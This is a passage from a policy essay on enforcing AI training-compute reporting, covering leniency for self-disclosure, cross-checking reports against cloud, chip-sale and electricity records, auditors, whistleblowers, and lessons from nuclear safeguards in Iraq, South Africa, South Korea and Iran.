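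In Langenmayr's model, offering leniency to those who confess leads more people to evade tax, because they can evade while the chance of detection looks low and confess if it rises. Kaplow and Shavell did not find this effect because the chance of detection is constant in their model.

Suppose the example developer must decide now whether to report, and expects p to turn out to be either 5% or 20%, with equal probability. Without leniency, concealing would cost $55 million if p is 5% and $220 million if it is 20%, or about $138 million on average, so the developer reports on time for $100 million. Now suppose it can confess later at a total cost of $105 million. It would stay silent if p turned out to be 5% and confess if it was 20%, so concealing would cost only $80 million on average, which gives a developer that would otherwise have reported on time a reason to hide its run.

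To prevent this, a confession has to cost at least $145 million. The authority could keep the 50% chance of a delay and raise the fine from $5 million to $45 million. A developer that had hidden its run would still confess if p turned out to be 20%, because silence would cost it $220 million. Langenmayr similarly recommends a higher fine after disclosure when a government expects detection to become more likely. A compute authority that is about to gain access to cloud records should therefore avoid announcing a generous offer long in advance.

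Langenmayr tested the theory using quarterly data on deposits in offshore banking centres. She compared American deposits with those of a "synthetic" United States, a weighted combination of other countries chosen to match American deposits and economic conditions before 2009. Canada made up 77% of it, and Austria, Luxembourg and Sweden the rest. After the programme began, deposits fell for both, but they fell less for the actual United States. When she repeated the comparison for countries that had not introduced a programme, she found no comparable gap.

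Langenmayr concludes that the programme increased evasion. The evidence that evasion rose is stronger than the evidence for how much it rose, because some of the deposits were lawful, the financial crisis affected countries differently, and worries about the euro may have reduced European deposits in 2010.

Even so, Langenmayr thinks governments should usually offer leniency, because it saves so much work. She surveyed German tax offices and received 18 answers from 12 of the 16 states. About 60% said a disclosure greatly reduced the effort needed to assess the tax, although some reported extra work to check the facts. She roughly estimates that assessing the tax takes an average of six and a half working days with a disclosure and 56 without one.

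Leniency could save a compute authority even more effort, because the developer has the logs of a hidden run, while investigators would have to reconstruct it from bills and partial records. But the authority wants information about dangerous models rather than revenue, and that information may be much less useful if it comes after the developer has released the model.

### Export controls

American export controls, the field closest to compute, offer leniency to companies that disclose their own violations. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Administrative and Enforcement Provisions* (2024) changed how the bureau treats these companies. For a violation that officials do not consider egregious, the starting penalty is at most half the value of the transaction if the company disclosed the violation and at most the full value if it did not. Officials then adjust the penalty for the circumstances.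 The bureau also treats a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation as a reason for a heavier penalty.

Before this rule, starting penalties had caps of $125,000 with disclosure and $250,000 without it, which the bureau considered too low to deter large violations. For an unlawful $100 million chip sale, the caps are now $50 million and $100 million. Disclosure can therefore save a company far more than before, but if officials charge these maximums, it lowers the expected penalty only when the chance of detection exceeds 50%. If officials instead sought the legal maximum of twice the transaction value from companies that stayed silent, that threshold would fall to 25%. By Kaplow and Shavell's reasoning, a 50% discount is too small for violations that officials rarely detect.

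Disclosure can also lead to a restriction. The rules forbid a company to continue certain dealings in goods it knows were exported unlawfully, and a company that discloses a possible violation can no longer claim ignorance. It may ask the bureau for permission to continue, but permission does not cancel its liability for the original violation. Data-centre operators could face this problem with their chips, including operators that must apply for a licence during the current 90-day period.

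Recent cases suggest that disclosure reduces penalties, but by an uncertain amount. The engineering company Exyte disclosed its own violations and paid $1.5 million, against a legal maximum of more than $5 million, according to Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (2026). That 70% difference probably overstates the discount, because a company that stayed silent would not necessarily have paid the maximum. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke thinks the case confirms that the bureau will fine companies in politically sensitive cases even if they disclose. It warns that if officials become harsher towards companies that disclose, companies may deal with violations internally rather than report them.

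The bureau can also refer a disclosed violation to the Justice Department for criminal prosecution. Mondaq's *DOJ Confirms New Corporate Enforcement Policy Applies to Export Control and Sanctions* reports that the department now has a single disclosure policy that covers export controls. The policy builds on 2025 changes that gave companies a clearer path to avoiding prosecution. A compute authority would need a similar agreement with prosecutors and export control officials, since a developer would gain little from a waived fine if its disclosure led to a criminal case.

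### Safe harbours in AI policy

The European Commission gave some AI developers temporary leniency. In 2025 it invited them to sign a voluntary code of practice on complying with the AI Act. It promised that, until August 2026, it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out all their commitments as acting in good faith, and would help them comply instead of penalising them. That period has ended, but the Act still requires the Commission to consider a developer's commitments under the code when it sets a fine.

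This approach gives a developer a reason to admit that its safety work is incomplete. A developer that has deliberately hidden a training run has much less reason to come forward, because it would struggle to show good faith. Even if the Commission reduced the fine, it could still restrict the model. California's SB 53 has a similar limit. It excuses some false statements about risk if they were reasonable at the time and made in good faith, but this exception does not help a developer that knowingly failed to report.

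Other proposals would protect the people who check developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends a conditional safe harbour for auditors and safety researchers, and Bommasani and colleagues recommend one for outside evaluators. Otherwise, a small audit firm might refuse to examine a risky system because the developer could sue over an unfavourable finding, and a researcher who tests a model's weaknesses might lose access to it. To qualify, auditors and researchers would have to test under disclosed rules, handle sensitive information properly and report their findings responsibly.

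Such protection could help compute reporting indirectly. An auditor that discovers an unreported run would have less to fear from exposing it, which would raise p for the developer. Brundage and colleagues are much more cautious about protecting developers themselves. They warn against giving companies "something for nothing", such as broad protection from liability in exchange for a shallow audit. A safe harbour for missed compute reports could have the same flaw if developers could qualify just by filing a form.

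### Conditions for leniency

The offer of leniency must become less generous as officials get closer to finding the run. Suppose the chance that they find it is 10% today but will rise to 50% if they question the developer's cloud provider. If the terms stay the same until officials prove the case, the developer can wait for that questioning and confess then. Kaplow and Shavell recommend a large reduction in the penalty when officials have little evidence and a small one when they have a lot. The EPA grants leniency only for violations disclosed within 21 days of discovery, and excludes those an inspector would have found anyway.

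A deadline that starts when a developer discovers the problem suits one that miscounted its compute. It is less suitable for a developer that hid a run on purpose, because that developer knew from the start and would have missed the deadline before it considered confessing. To encourage such developers to come forward, an authority could raise the fine for each month they delay and end the offer of leniency when an investigation begins.

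Prompt reports are often incomplete, so a sensible rule would let companies report in two stages. The Bureau of Industry and Security asks companies to notify it as soon as possible after finding a significant violation, then gives them 180 days to submit a full account. It recommends that they review the previous five years and gives no credit for violations they leave out. A company must also certify that its account is true to the best of its knowledge.

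Without a completeness condition, a developer with two hidden runs could confess to the smaller one and use its new reputation for honesty to keep the larger one hidden. Toffel and Short found that regulators reduce their scrutiny of companies that disclose, which makes this a realistic risk. Kaplow and Shavell's model suggests that officials should continue to examine people who confess to minor offences, though less often than those who confess to nothing, and impose the maximum penalty on anyone they catch lying.

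The developer also has to correct the violation by filing the true total and completing any evaluations it skipped. Otherwise it could pay the reduced fine and keep ignoring the law. But if it has to withdraw its model until the evaluations are complete, it may lose the same $200 million it was trying to protect, which could again discourage disclosure. The authority could let the developer keep operating under temporary safeguards unless the first tests showed a serious danger. It could also charge the developer for what it gained by avoiding a delay, as the EPA does, but confessing would still have to cost the developer less than staying silent.

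Repeated leniency encourages developers to wait for the next offer. The IRS warned in 2009 that later terms might be worse, but the penalty on offshore assets rose only from 20% to 25% in 2011 and 27.5% in 2012. Anyone who had ignored the first deadline could still get much better terms than the ordinary penalties. The EPA generally refuses leniency if a similar violation occurred at the same facility within the past three years. A similar bar for compute reporting should apply to the developer and its affiliates rather than to each model, because a developer could otherwise claim leniency again for every new run.

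A standing offer of leniency that each developer can use once avoids the cycle of deadlines and extensions. But it gives every developer one chance to hide a run and confess later, so a substantial fine is still needed.

Most schemes also exclude violations that cause serious harm. The EPA's policy excludes those that cause serious actual harm or may present an imminent danger. Without such an exclusion, a developer whose unreported model had contributed to a deadly attack could confess the next day and pay a small fine. But if the exclusion is broad, developers that have just discovered a dangerous capability in a hidden model lose the incentive to confess when an early warning would be most useful. Kaplow and Shavell note that early notice of a toxic spill can help officials limit the damage. A compute law could exclude harm that has already happened but reduce the fine for a developer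 that reports a danger beforehand, while leaving officials free to restrict the model.

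## Checking reports against other records

Fines and offers of leniency influence a developer only if it thinks the authority might discover a hidden run. The authority can raise the probability of discovery, p, by comparing the developer's report with third-party records, such as a cloud provider's bills. Studies of taxpayers and polluting factories suggest that third-party records can almost eliminate false reporting of the items they cover, although firms may then misreport other items instead.

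### Wages and rented chips

In Denmark, employers, banks and pension funds report directly to the tax authority what they pay people. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) measured whether people evade less tax on this income than on income that only they report. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of a representative sample of 42,784 taxpayers (NBER, *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*) and did not audit the other half.

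The working-paper version of *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* reports an evasion rate of 0.3% for income reported by third parties and 37% for income taxpayers reported themselves. The true rate for self-reported income was probably higher, since auditors could count only the evasion they found. Total evasion was low because third parties reported 95% of all income. The following year, the tax authority sent some taxpayers letters threatening an audit. The letters led people to declare more self-reported income but had no effect on third-party-reported income, which had almost no evasion left to correct.

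A developer that rents its chips is like a Danish wage earner, because the cloud provider knows how much compute the developer used. A developer with its own data centres is more like a self-employed builder. Requiring cloud providers to report large customers would therefore work well for rented training but do little to check Google's reports, since Google trains its models on its own chips in its own data centres.

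Cloud providers also have less to lose from reporting than developers do. At the prices assumed earlier, the example developer pays about $35 million to rent chips for its main run. Suppose $10 million of that is profit for the provider, which thinks it has a 50% chance of losing the contract if it reports. Its expected loss from reporting is $5 million, compared with $100 million for the developer. A $50 million fine would make the provider report if it saw at least an 8% chance of being caught. At a similar chance, it would take a $900 million fine to make the developer report.

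The developer could pay the provider to understate the developer's usage, just as an employer and its staff could agree to declare lower wages and share the tax they save. Kleven, Kreiner and Saez, in *Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much?*, explain why large firms rarely manage this. Many employees need accurate records to do their jobs, and any one of them can show those records to the government. The same is true of a large cloud provider, whose engineers, sales staff and accountants all work with the usage data. Collusion is more likely with a small provider, or with one that owns part of its customer. Amazon and Google, for example, both hold shares in Anthropic and rent chips to it.

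### Other outside records

Cloud bills are one of several records that an authority could use.

| Record | What it can show | What it cannot show | Keeper's reasons to understate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud bills and usage logs | Chips rented, for how long and by which account | What the customer computed, or who is behind a shell company | Keeping the customer, though lower bills also mean lower revenue |
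| Chip sales | Number and type of chips, and the first buyer | Resale, present location and use | Strong if the buyer is restricted, otherwise weak |
| Electricity meters | A site's consumption, hour by hour | Which model the power trained, or power generated on site | Almost none for a utility that charges by consumption |
| Satellite images | Buildings, cooling equipment and power lines | The chips inside and their use | Almost none for a commercial operator |

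Cloud spending is hard to falsify because it appears in both the customer's accounts and the provider's. But a large developer spends so much that a single training run barely changes the total. According to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You), Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At $2.50 an hour, that would rent about 4 billion H100-hours, enough for 5.7×10^27 FLOP at 40% of top speed. A run of 10^26 FLOP would use less than 2% of that compute.

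A developer's chip purchases limit how much training it could have done on its own chips. A firm with 1,000 H100s would need nearly ten months to reach 10^25 FLOP, while a firm with 10,000 would need less than a month. Officials could therefore use sales records to decide which developers to question, and could reasonably leave the smaller firm alone for a while. These records become less reliable as owners resell chips or move them abroad. They also don't cover chips that companies design for their own use, although the factories that make those chips still have shipping records.

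Electricity data can help distinguish training from answering customers' questions. A large training run draws fairly steady power for weeks, while power use for customers rises and falls with the time of day. A developer can blur the difference by running both at one site, or by filling quiet hours with experiments. The example developer could also hide its main run in a larger site's consumption. The run needs about 6,500 H100s for 90 days. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including servers and cooling, these draw roughly 9 megawatts, while a site with 100,000 H100s draws about 140 megawatts.

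Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose placing power sensors inside data centres and comparing their readings with the declared work. This method could work with existing chips, but some technical problems remain unsolved. They treat satellite images as a weaker supplement. An image can reveal an undeclared site with a large substation, but 9 megawatts of chips would fit in an unremarkable industrial building.

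### Reconciling chips with declared runs

Outside records mostly measure how many chips a developer has, whereas the law asks how much compute it used to train a particular model. An authority has to account for the difference between the two. Suppose cloud and sales records show that the example developer had 100,000 H100s for 90 days. Each chip can perform about 990 trillion operations per second, so at 40% of top speed the fleet could have completed

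100,000 × 9.9×10^14 × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 3×10^26 FLOP.

The developer has declared its main run of 2×10^25 FLOP. The difference is large enough for 14 more runs of that size, but this does not mean the developer hid any, because the calculation assumes every chip spent all 90 days training. In practice, many chips would have been answering customers' requests (inference). Others would have been running experiments, or sitting idle because of faults, maintenance or delayed installation.

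The result also depends heavily on the assumed 40%. If the chips achieved only 35%, the total would fall by about 4×10^25 FLOP, twice the compute used in the main run. Inference often uses a smaller share of a chip's arithmetic speed than training does, which makes a comparison in FLOP even less reliable. Comparing chip-hours is better because they do not depend on how efficiently the chips worked. The fleet had 216 million chip-hours, and the invented figures in the table show how the developer might account for them.

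| Use | Millions of chip-hours | Record to check it against |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 14 | Training logs |
| Second, smaller model | 9 | Training logs |
| Answering customers' requests | 110 | Bills sent to customers |
| Other experiments | 45 | A random sample of jobs |
| Idle | 15 | Electricity use and fault reports |
| Unexplained | 23 | None yet |

The unexplained hours would be enough for a run of about 3.3×10^25 FLOP, well above the threshold of 10^25. They could also come from missing logs or a team that forgot to record its tests. A run that began before the 90-day period or continued past it would also complicate the figures, so officials would need to compare consecutive periods.

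If officials told the developer that 23 million hours were missing, it could add that many to "other experiments". Ecuadorian firms did something similar with their tax returns. *Dodging the Taxman* (2017), by Paul Carrillo, Dina Pomeranz and Monica Singhal, studies a natural experiment in which the tax authority notified firms that they had declared less revenue than other records showed. Many firms did not respond. Those that amended their returns declared more revenue, and matched the authority's estimate if the notice had included one. But they also raised their reported costs by 96 cents for every extra dollar of revenue. At a tax rate of 25%, an extra $100,000 of declared revenue would therefore have produced $1,000 in tax instead of $25,000.

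Some of the added costs may have been real, since a firm that hides a sale may also hide the purchases behind it. But the almost complete offset suggests that many firms reported whatever costs they needed. Joel Slemrod and colleagues found a similar but weaker response in the United States after card companies began reporting small businesses' takings to the tax authority.

A developer that cannot dispute its total compute can still subtract inference, experiments and idle time from it, much as the Ecuadorian firms deducted costs. An authority that checks only the number of chips may therefore raise p very little. It also needs evidence on the deductions, preferably from people outside the company. For example, customers' payments can support a claim about inference, and a utility's meter can show that supposedly idle chips were drawing full power. Officials should also ask for the developer's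 figures before revealing their own estimate, because otherwise the developer may declare only as much as they already know about.

Most gaps between reports and other records will probably have innocent explanations. Suppose an authority checks 40 developers, two of which are hiding a run. If its test flags 80% of dishonest developers and 15% of honest ones, it will on average flag about six honest developers and fewer than two dishonest ones. A gap therefore justifies further questions, but on its own it is poor evidence for a fine or a restriction.

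### Evaluators inside the company

Outside records contain little information about experiments, so someone has to examine the company's own logs. If the company chooses and pays that person, the check may be almost useless. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan showed this in a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). The state required the plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under this usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for airborne particles, but 59% actually did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit.

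For about half of the plants, Duflo and her colleagues assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants reduced their pollution. The changes weren't tested separately, so it is hard to tell which mattered most.

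AI companies have begun to let outside evaluators work inside them, but so far the companies choose whom to admit. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announced a plan to embed evaluators from several organisations, who would have access comparable to that of the company's internal risk staff and would monitor figures such as how it divides its compute. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a non-profit evaluator, employee-like access, and said in "An update on independent evaluators" that it could not veto their reports.

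An evaluator with this access can see details missing from cloud bills, for example which experiments contributed to a finished model. The company can still hide a run by keeping it out of the logs or training the model under another name. The evaluator also has a reason to be cautious in its findings, because it might lose future access if its report is critical.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how an independent check works in practice, although it examined the speed of Anthropic's research rather than its compute totals. METR had internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed employees, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its work, but AI companies give it access and free use of their models. METR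 could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR was allowed to disclose that evidence had been redacted.

Redactions would matter less for a compute report, because an evaluator could confirm a total to the authority and show it the logs without publishing them. The evaluator's dependence on the company's goodwill is harder to fix. As in Gujarat, an authority could randomly assign evaluators from an approved list, pay them from a levy on all large developers and have a second team repeat part of each check. Only a few organisations have the necessary skills, so the same evaluators would return to the same companies fairly often. The repeat checks would then be especially important, since random assignment from a list of four names does little to stop evaluators and companies from becoming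 too comfortable with each other.

### Whistleblowers

An employee can reveal a run that the company has hidden from evaluators, and can explain who ordered it and why. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but say their effect is uncertain because it depends on how many people know of a violation and how loyal they are. Inspectors can also interview several engineers separately about a quarter's work and look for discrepancies in their accounts, though engineers who have prepared together can lie consistently.

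A whistleblower may not know how much compute a run used in total. An engineer who worked on one stage of a divided run might think the whole project was small, and one with a grievance might exaggerate. Officials can judge such a claim much better if the employee brings a copy of the job records or tells them where to look. To reduce the fear of dismissal, SB 53 protects some California employees from retaliation, and *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing advanced AI models, called for stronger protection under federal law.

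Rewards could encourage more people to speak up. In large cases, the US tax agency pays informants 15% to 30% of the money it recovers. At 15%, someone who exposed the example developer would receive $135 million from a $900 million fine, but only $150,000 from a $1 million fine, which is less than many AI engineers earn in a year. A low maximum fine would therefore weaken whistleblowing too, unless the state paid rewards from other funds. If a reward raised each person's chance of exposing the run from 1% to 2%, the chance that at least one of 50 people exposed it would rise from about 40% to 64%. Large rewards may also attract false claims, which take time to investigate.

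Whistleblowers are valuable partly because they do not depend on the same records as other checks. Suppose cloud records have a 15% chance of revealing the example developer's hidden run, electricity data 10% and employees 20%. If these chances are independent, p, the chance that at least one source reveals the run, is about 39%. That is well above the 9% needed to make the developer report under the $900 million fine, but below the 50% needed under the $1 million fine. If officials relied instead on three summaries that the developer had prepared from one log, falsifying that log could keep all three from revealing the run.

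### Dean and Larsen's audit scheme

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026) describes a detailed method for auditing how a company divides its compute. The method is part of a plan to slow AI development, but it does not depend on the rest of that plan.

The company would first log every job on its chips. For each one, it would record the type and number of chips, the time and the user. For research jobs, it would also keep the code and data and record any other jobs that each one started. For inference, it would record the model, the number of tokens processed and whether the results were later used in training. It would also keep the transcripts unless the customer's contract forbade it.

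Next, the company would convert hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-hours. Together, people and AI systems would sort the jobs, mainly to separate "capabilities" work, which makes models more capable, from other research. In Dean and Larsen's example, capabilities research takes 64% of a company's compute, serving customers takes 19%, other research takes 4%, and 7% is idle.

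The company would then publish the results, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify them. The company would have to explain its method, list any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve, and estimate the error. It would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects it had classed as unrelated to capabilities, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. Frequent reports would make it harder for the company to pick a flattering period. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reported that Anthropic's published estimate of how much research compute went to safety covered only one week in July.

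Sampling in proportion to compute is a good defence against splitting. If a disguised run makes up 10% of the compute in the sampled category, 30 selections have about a 96% chance of including at least one part of it, however many jobs the company divides it into. At 1%, the chance is about 26%. The auditor still has to recognise a selected job as part of the disguised run, which is difficult if the job is small and the company has described it plausibly.

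Dean and Larsen think a determined company could defeat the basic version of the scheme. They estimate that additional auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even under strong pressure to cheat, though this figure does not come from a trial. In their post presenting *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), they write that they are "not very confident in any given detail" of the proposal.

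The 6% figure holds only if the auditor knows about all of the company's compute. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) separates checking how visible compute is used from checking that there is no hidden compute, and a company could cheat on either. It might rent chips through another firm, or have an outside company do the research and bring in the results. The logs must also describe each job correctly, and the company and auditor must agree on what counts as capabilities work. Dean and Larsen accept that many cases are unclear. They particularly worry about outside compute and misclassified work, because both kinds of error can grow without anyone intending to deceive.

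A 6% error may be small enough for checking how a company divides its compute, but it is large compared with a single training run. If the 6% applies to total compute, the error for the fleet of 100,000 H100s is 13 million chip-hours, almost as many as the example developer's main run used. For a company that spends $10 billion a quarter on chips at the earlier rental price, the error would be about 3.4×10^26 FLOP, enough for three runs above California's threshold.

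A compute authority could also use the same logs to work backwards from a finished model. The auditor would follow the links between jobs to find which training stages, data and earlier models contributed to it, then add up their compute to get the total for the model that the AI Act requires. This method would miss a model that the company had trained and kept secret, so the authority would still need to reconcile the chip-hours of the whole fleet.

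Dean and Larsen recommend that companies put the disclosure in the safety framework that SB 53 requires, and later in financial reports or another channel where a false statement brings real liability. They expect executives who might be liable to check the figures more carefully themselves. This would not stop executives who intended to lie, but it might expose staff who had hidden work from them.

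### Privacy, trade secrets and cost

Cloud records cover many customers who have nothing to do with advanced AI, so a provider could report to officials only customers above a certain number of chip-hours, with their names, chip types and dates. Detecting split runs, as Seferis and Fist propose, requires a lower cut-off and some sharing between providers, so it affects more customers. Transcripts of users' conversations are much more sensitive, and an auditor can usually check inference against token counts and payments without reading them.

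Developers have more to fear from disclosing research logs. A list of experiments could show a competitor which ideas worked, and Anthropic gave a similar reason for redacting parts of METR's report. Some researchers want to solve this with equipment that checks the work and releases only an agreed result. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes one design, in which network devices copy the traffic between chips, and a secure facility repeats part of the computation. An official would learn, without seeing the code or the model, that a declared total was correct.

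This equipment is not ready. Baker and colleagues expect that developers could circumvent the technical methods until substantial research has been done. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, still judged the tools unready in a December 2026 survey, *Recent work on AI workload verification*. For now, an authority has to rely on contracts, secure reading rooms and penalties for leaks. Baker and colleagues also warn that verification can concentrate information and power. They would limit verification to uses of thousands of chips for several months, which would cover the example developer's main run but exclude most universities and small companies.

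An audit's direct cost is modest for a large developer. If the audit team and the staff who assist it cost the example developer $4 million, c rises by that amount and the detection probability needed with the small fine rises from about 50% to 52%. An audit that raised p from 5% to 20% would easily make up for this. The same $4 million would be a serious burden for a small firm with a single $17.5 million training run, so a shorter check based on its cloud bills would make more sense.

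### Whether developers would still need to report

If outside records are good enough, an authority might not need developers to report at all. Danish tax practice partly supports this idea. The tax authority fills in most of a person's return from third-party reports, and many people only have to confirm it. A compute authority could similarly calculate each developer's chip-hours from cloud and sales records. Officials would then receive that information whether or not the developer feared restriction. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes Anthropic's view that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

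But third parties report 95% of Danish income, and a comparable share of compute is unlikely to be visible to outsiders in the near future. Large developers increasingly use their own data centres, and outside records cannot show which chip-hours belong to a particular model. These records also cover only past use, whereas the AI Act requires notice once a developer knows that its model will cross the threshold. Only the developer can give this early notice and report the compute used for data generation and fine-tuning, which the legal total includes.

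Outside records can still make the required report much shorter. A developer that rents all its chips might file only the model's name, its planned size and the share of its cloud usage that went into training, and let the provider supply the rest. A developer with its own data centres would have to file more, because fewer outsiders can confirm its figures. The shorter report would also give developers a reason to rent from providers that report. Officials should send developers a completed form to confirm only if the outside records are nearly complete. The Ecuadorian firms matched the authority's figure when they knew it, and a developer with unrecorded chips could likewise confirm the form and leave those chips out.

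## When the reporter is a state: evidence from nuclear safeguards

Governments may one day have to declare their countries' chips and large training runs to one another. No court can fine a state as it would a company, and a rival might use the declaration to plan an attack. The closest precedent is nuclear safeguards, the declarations and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Some countries have admitted secret nuclear work and suffered little for it, while others have faced sanctions and bombing.

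### How safeguards work

Nearly every country belongs to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which came into force in 1970. All members except the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and must accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. In return, the treaty recognises their right to civil nuclear technology.

A state first declares its nuclear material and the design of its facilities, then reports each later change. Inspectors compare these reports with a plant's own records, count and weigh items, and analyse samples. Their seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved material between visits. The IAEA treats 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb, and aims to check such material every month.

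These checks show whether a declaration is correct, meaning that the declared material is where the state says it is. They are much less able to show whether the declaration is complete, because routine inspections mainly cover declared places. The IAEA introduced a supplementary agreement, the Additional Protocol, in 1997 to address this gap. States that adopt it also declare uranium mines, certain research and the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit more places, usually at 24 hours' notice, and swab surfaces for traces of undeclared work. More than 140 countries have brought a protocol into force, but Iran has not.

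If a state can't explain a discrepancy, the IAEA's director general reports it to the agency's 35-nation Board of Governors. The Board can find the state in non-compliance and refer the case to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. The Board has a lot of discretion over what counts as non-compliance, so r, the probability that a report leads to a restriction, depends partly on diplomacy.

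| Country | What it disclosed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq before 1991 | Reactors and their fuel, but not its enrichment programme | No sanctions over the hidden programme |
| Iraq, 1991 to 2003 | Weapons programmes, in stages and under compulsion | A continuing embargo, then invasion |
| South Africa, 1991 to 1993 | Its nuclear material, then six dismantled bombs | No penalty |
| South Korea, 2004 | Small undeclared experiments | Criticism, but no referral |
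| Iran since 2002 | Much of its programme, often after others had exposed it | Sanctions, temporary relief, then air strikes |

### Iraq before and after 1991

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed a reactor at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, that Iraq had declared and placed under safeguards. Iraq then developed a secret programme to enrich uranium, partly at the same site. Inspectors visited Tuwaitha about twice a year and found the declared fuel in place. Iraq's declaration was largely correct but far from complete, and the inspectors were unlikely to discover what it left out.

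After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to disclose and destroy its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes. Iraq's first declaration omitted its uranium enrichment work. That June, Iraqi soldiers fired into the air as inspectors photographed trucks carrying enrichment equipment, and Iraq admitted the enrichment programme in July. It also secretly destroyed some weapons without keeping records good enough to prove it later.

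Coe and Vaynman (2019) recount in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that Iraq concealed most of its biological weapons programme until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in 1995. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Inspectors could not confirm the suspension, and the United States invaded in 2003 largely because it believed the programmes continued.

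Iraq had little to gain from telling the truth. The Security Council had linked the end of the oil embargo to disarmament, but in 1997 the US secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, rejected the view that disarmament alone should end sanctions. A government that expects to be restricted whatever it declares will weigh only the other disadvantages of disclosure against the risk of being punished for hiding something.

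### South Africa and South Korea

South Africa built six nuclear bombs before it joined the NPT. President F. W. de Klerk had them dismantled, and the country joined in July 1991. It declared its nuclear material that autumn but did not mention the bombs until March 1993, when de Klerk told parliament about them.

South Africa had already given up its nuclear weapons when it disclosed them, so it had almost nothing to lose from a restriction. It had also built them before it had a treaty obligation not to, so there was no clear breach to punish. The government invited inspectors to visit any relevant site and gave them years of operating records from its enrichment plant, which they used to estimate how much uranium the plant had produced. In Iraq, poor records made the same check much harder.

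The disclosure also came while South Africa was negotiating the end of white rule. Domestic political change of this kind can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's summary of Jane Vaynman's book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026). South Africa's experience is therefore weak evidence about what a government secure in power and with a working weapons programme would disclose.

South Korea had broken its obligation to report. In August 2004, six months after its Additional Protocol took effect, it told the IAEA that scientists had enriched about 0.2 grams of uranium with lasers in 2000. It also acknowledged older experiments, including one in 1982 that separated a small amount of plutonium. The IAEA already had reasons to be suspicious, including traces of plutonium in samples from the late 1990s.

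The Board expressed serious concern but did not refer South Korea to the Security Council. It noted that the quantities were small and that South Korea had cooperated. The laser sample contained less than a millionth of the amount of uranium-235 the IAEA associates with a bomb. South Korea was also an American ally, so its lenient treatment can't be attributed to its admission alone.

### Iran from 2002 to June 2025

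Iran hid parts of its nuclear programme for about 18 years. In August 2002 an exile group exposed two sites, including an enrichment plant at Natanz. Iran promised a full account in October 2003, and the Board held back from referring Iran to the Security Council. But the account omitted work on a more advanced centrifuge, which inspectors learned of within months. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in 2005 and referred it to the Council in 2006, and UN sanctions began that December.

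In September 2009, Iran told the IAEA about another enrichment plant, at Fordow. Four days later, the American, British and French leaders announced that their intelligence services had discovered it. Iran may have disclosed the plant because it knew the plant was about to be exposed. That would fit Langenmayr's point that people who conceal something usually confess only after they become more likely to be caught.

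In a 2015 agreement, Iran accepted wider inspections and strict limits on enrichment in exchange for relief from sanctions. The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits. President Trump nevertheless withdrew the United States from the agreement in 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019 and stopped applying the Additional Protocol in 2021. The sanctions returned despite Iran's accurate declarations, though not because of them, and other governments could reasonably doubt a similar promise of relief.

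### The strikes and what Iran says about them

On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in non-compliance. The same day, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day. The United States joined the 12-day campaign, which destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants. Israel and the United States attacked again on 28 February 2026, and that war also damaged nuclear sites, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. *Iran denounces 'political pressure' from UN nuclear watchdog*, an AFP report in Space War, notes that both wars began while Iran was negotiating with Washington.

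The timing does not show that the Isfahan declaration led to the attack. Israel must have prepared so large an operation well in advance. The IAEA also told its members in November 2026 that it still did not know the plant's exact location, so the attackers probably did not learn it from the agency.

Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026) reports a broader accusation by Mohammad Eslami, Iran's nuclear chief, that the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, relays information to Iran's enemies. The article gives no evidence for this. The locations of Natanz and Fordow had been public for years, so attackers did not need inspectors to find them. Inspectors also learn a plant's layout and where it keeps its material, which would be more useful to an attacker, but no public evidence shows that the IAEA passed on such details.

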